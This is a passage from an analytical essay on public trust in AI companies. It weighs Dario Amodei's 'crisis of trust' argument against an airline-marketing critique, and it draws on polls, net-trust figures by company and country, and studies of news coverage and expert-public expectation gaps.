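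Luck may have mattered too. In what economists call an information cascade, people copy each other instead of relying on their own judgment. For example, two people might publicly endorse a warning that a third privately doubts. If the third person thinks everyone is about equally well informed, two opinions outweigh one, so the third endorses it too. A fourth person then sees three endorsements, although the third added no new information, and the process continues. Early promotion by an algorithm or a popular account can start such a cascade, and as Lichtenberg notes, it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

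A view on X also shows only that the post appeared on someone's screen. To learn whether Coxon changed minds, pollsters would have to compare what the same people thought before and after reading him. His case fits the idea that people trust speakers who give something up, but it fits the other explanations equally well.

### Amodei's "crisis of trust" and the reply

Three weeks before Coxon resigned, Amodei explained why he thought the public dislikes AI. Some in the industry had blamed his warnings, but he called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in the August post on X in which he admitted that AI companies hadn't yet delivered on their promises. He said people suspect that companies and governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He thought this distrust went back decades and that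 advertising couldn't fix it. People would dismiss a commercial saying that AI will cure cancer as deceptive, and "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". Until then, he argued, being honest about the risks wouldn't hurt a company's credibility and might help it.

Gioino (2026) argued in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that talking about safety makes people think of danger. By the 1930s, airlines avoided advertisements that showed mountains, night flights or maintenance work, because these might remind customers of a crash. Pan Am advertised its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats in the 1980s, and then a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie in 1988. Gioino thinks Amodei's warnings reassure engineers, investors and business customers but frighten everyone else. When Altman first saw Anthropic's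 gloomy television advertisement, he thought it was satire.

Airlines could stop talking about danger because inspectors were checking their planes. American AI companies have no such inspectors yet, so although Gioino's advice is sensible marketing, the public would know less about the danger if the companies' leaders followed it.

The polls don't clearly support either of them. Distrust may be old, as Amodei says, but it has also grown recently. Gallup (2026) found Americans less likely than in past years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share who believed that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, although it had been 40% in 2023. Amodei was right that miracle claims aren't very persuasive, at least in the Engagious focus groups, where participants rejected many of the promises in a script praising AI.

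Laughlin's figures for the year to April 2026 show no consistent link between leaders' warnings about AI and lost trust, which we would expect to see if warnings drove customers away. Anthropic gained 1.4 points of net trust and OpenAI lost 2.2. Meta AI, whose chief executive plays down the danger, lost 5, and xAI, whose founder has warned about it for a decade, lost 5.5. Google's Gemini gained 6. Most of the difference probably comes from the products and what people think of the parent companies.

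Comparing countries is a rougher test. ChatGPT's net trust averaged about 10 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and roughly 30 points higher in the other countries that Morning Consult tracks. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the warnings. Gioino could argue that English speakers hear most of them, but they also hear most of the news about layoffs, lawsuits and data centers.

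### What reaches people through the news

Most people hear lab leaders through journalists, who choose what to quote. In a 2018 Reuters Institute study, Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined AI coverage in major British news outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. The study came out four years before ChatGPT, when extinction was a minor subject, so the proportions may be quite different now.

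A newer and much larger study looks at how journalists and others describe AI, not whom they quote. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found three recurring debates: how developers make AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. People tend to fall back on familiar views of each question, which makes it hard for anyone to get a nuanced position across. A leader who both fears AI and wants to build it faces this problem. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) adds that talk of existential risk benefits media companies as well as AI companies, which would give editors their own reason to prefer the most frightening part of an interview.

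People outside the industry also expect less from AI than people inside it. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes wide gaps between experts and the public over what AI will do to jobs, the economy and health care. In surveys Anthropic published in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of its employees who responded thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

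Anyone can try a chatbot, but most people have to rely on other people's forecasts of what future ones will do. Anthropic's staff may expect more from future models because they have seen unreleased ones, or because they work among people who share their hopes and own stock in the company. Outsiders could begin to tell which reason applies by asking staff what they have seen and what would change their minds.
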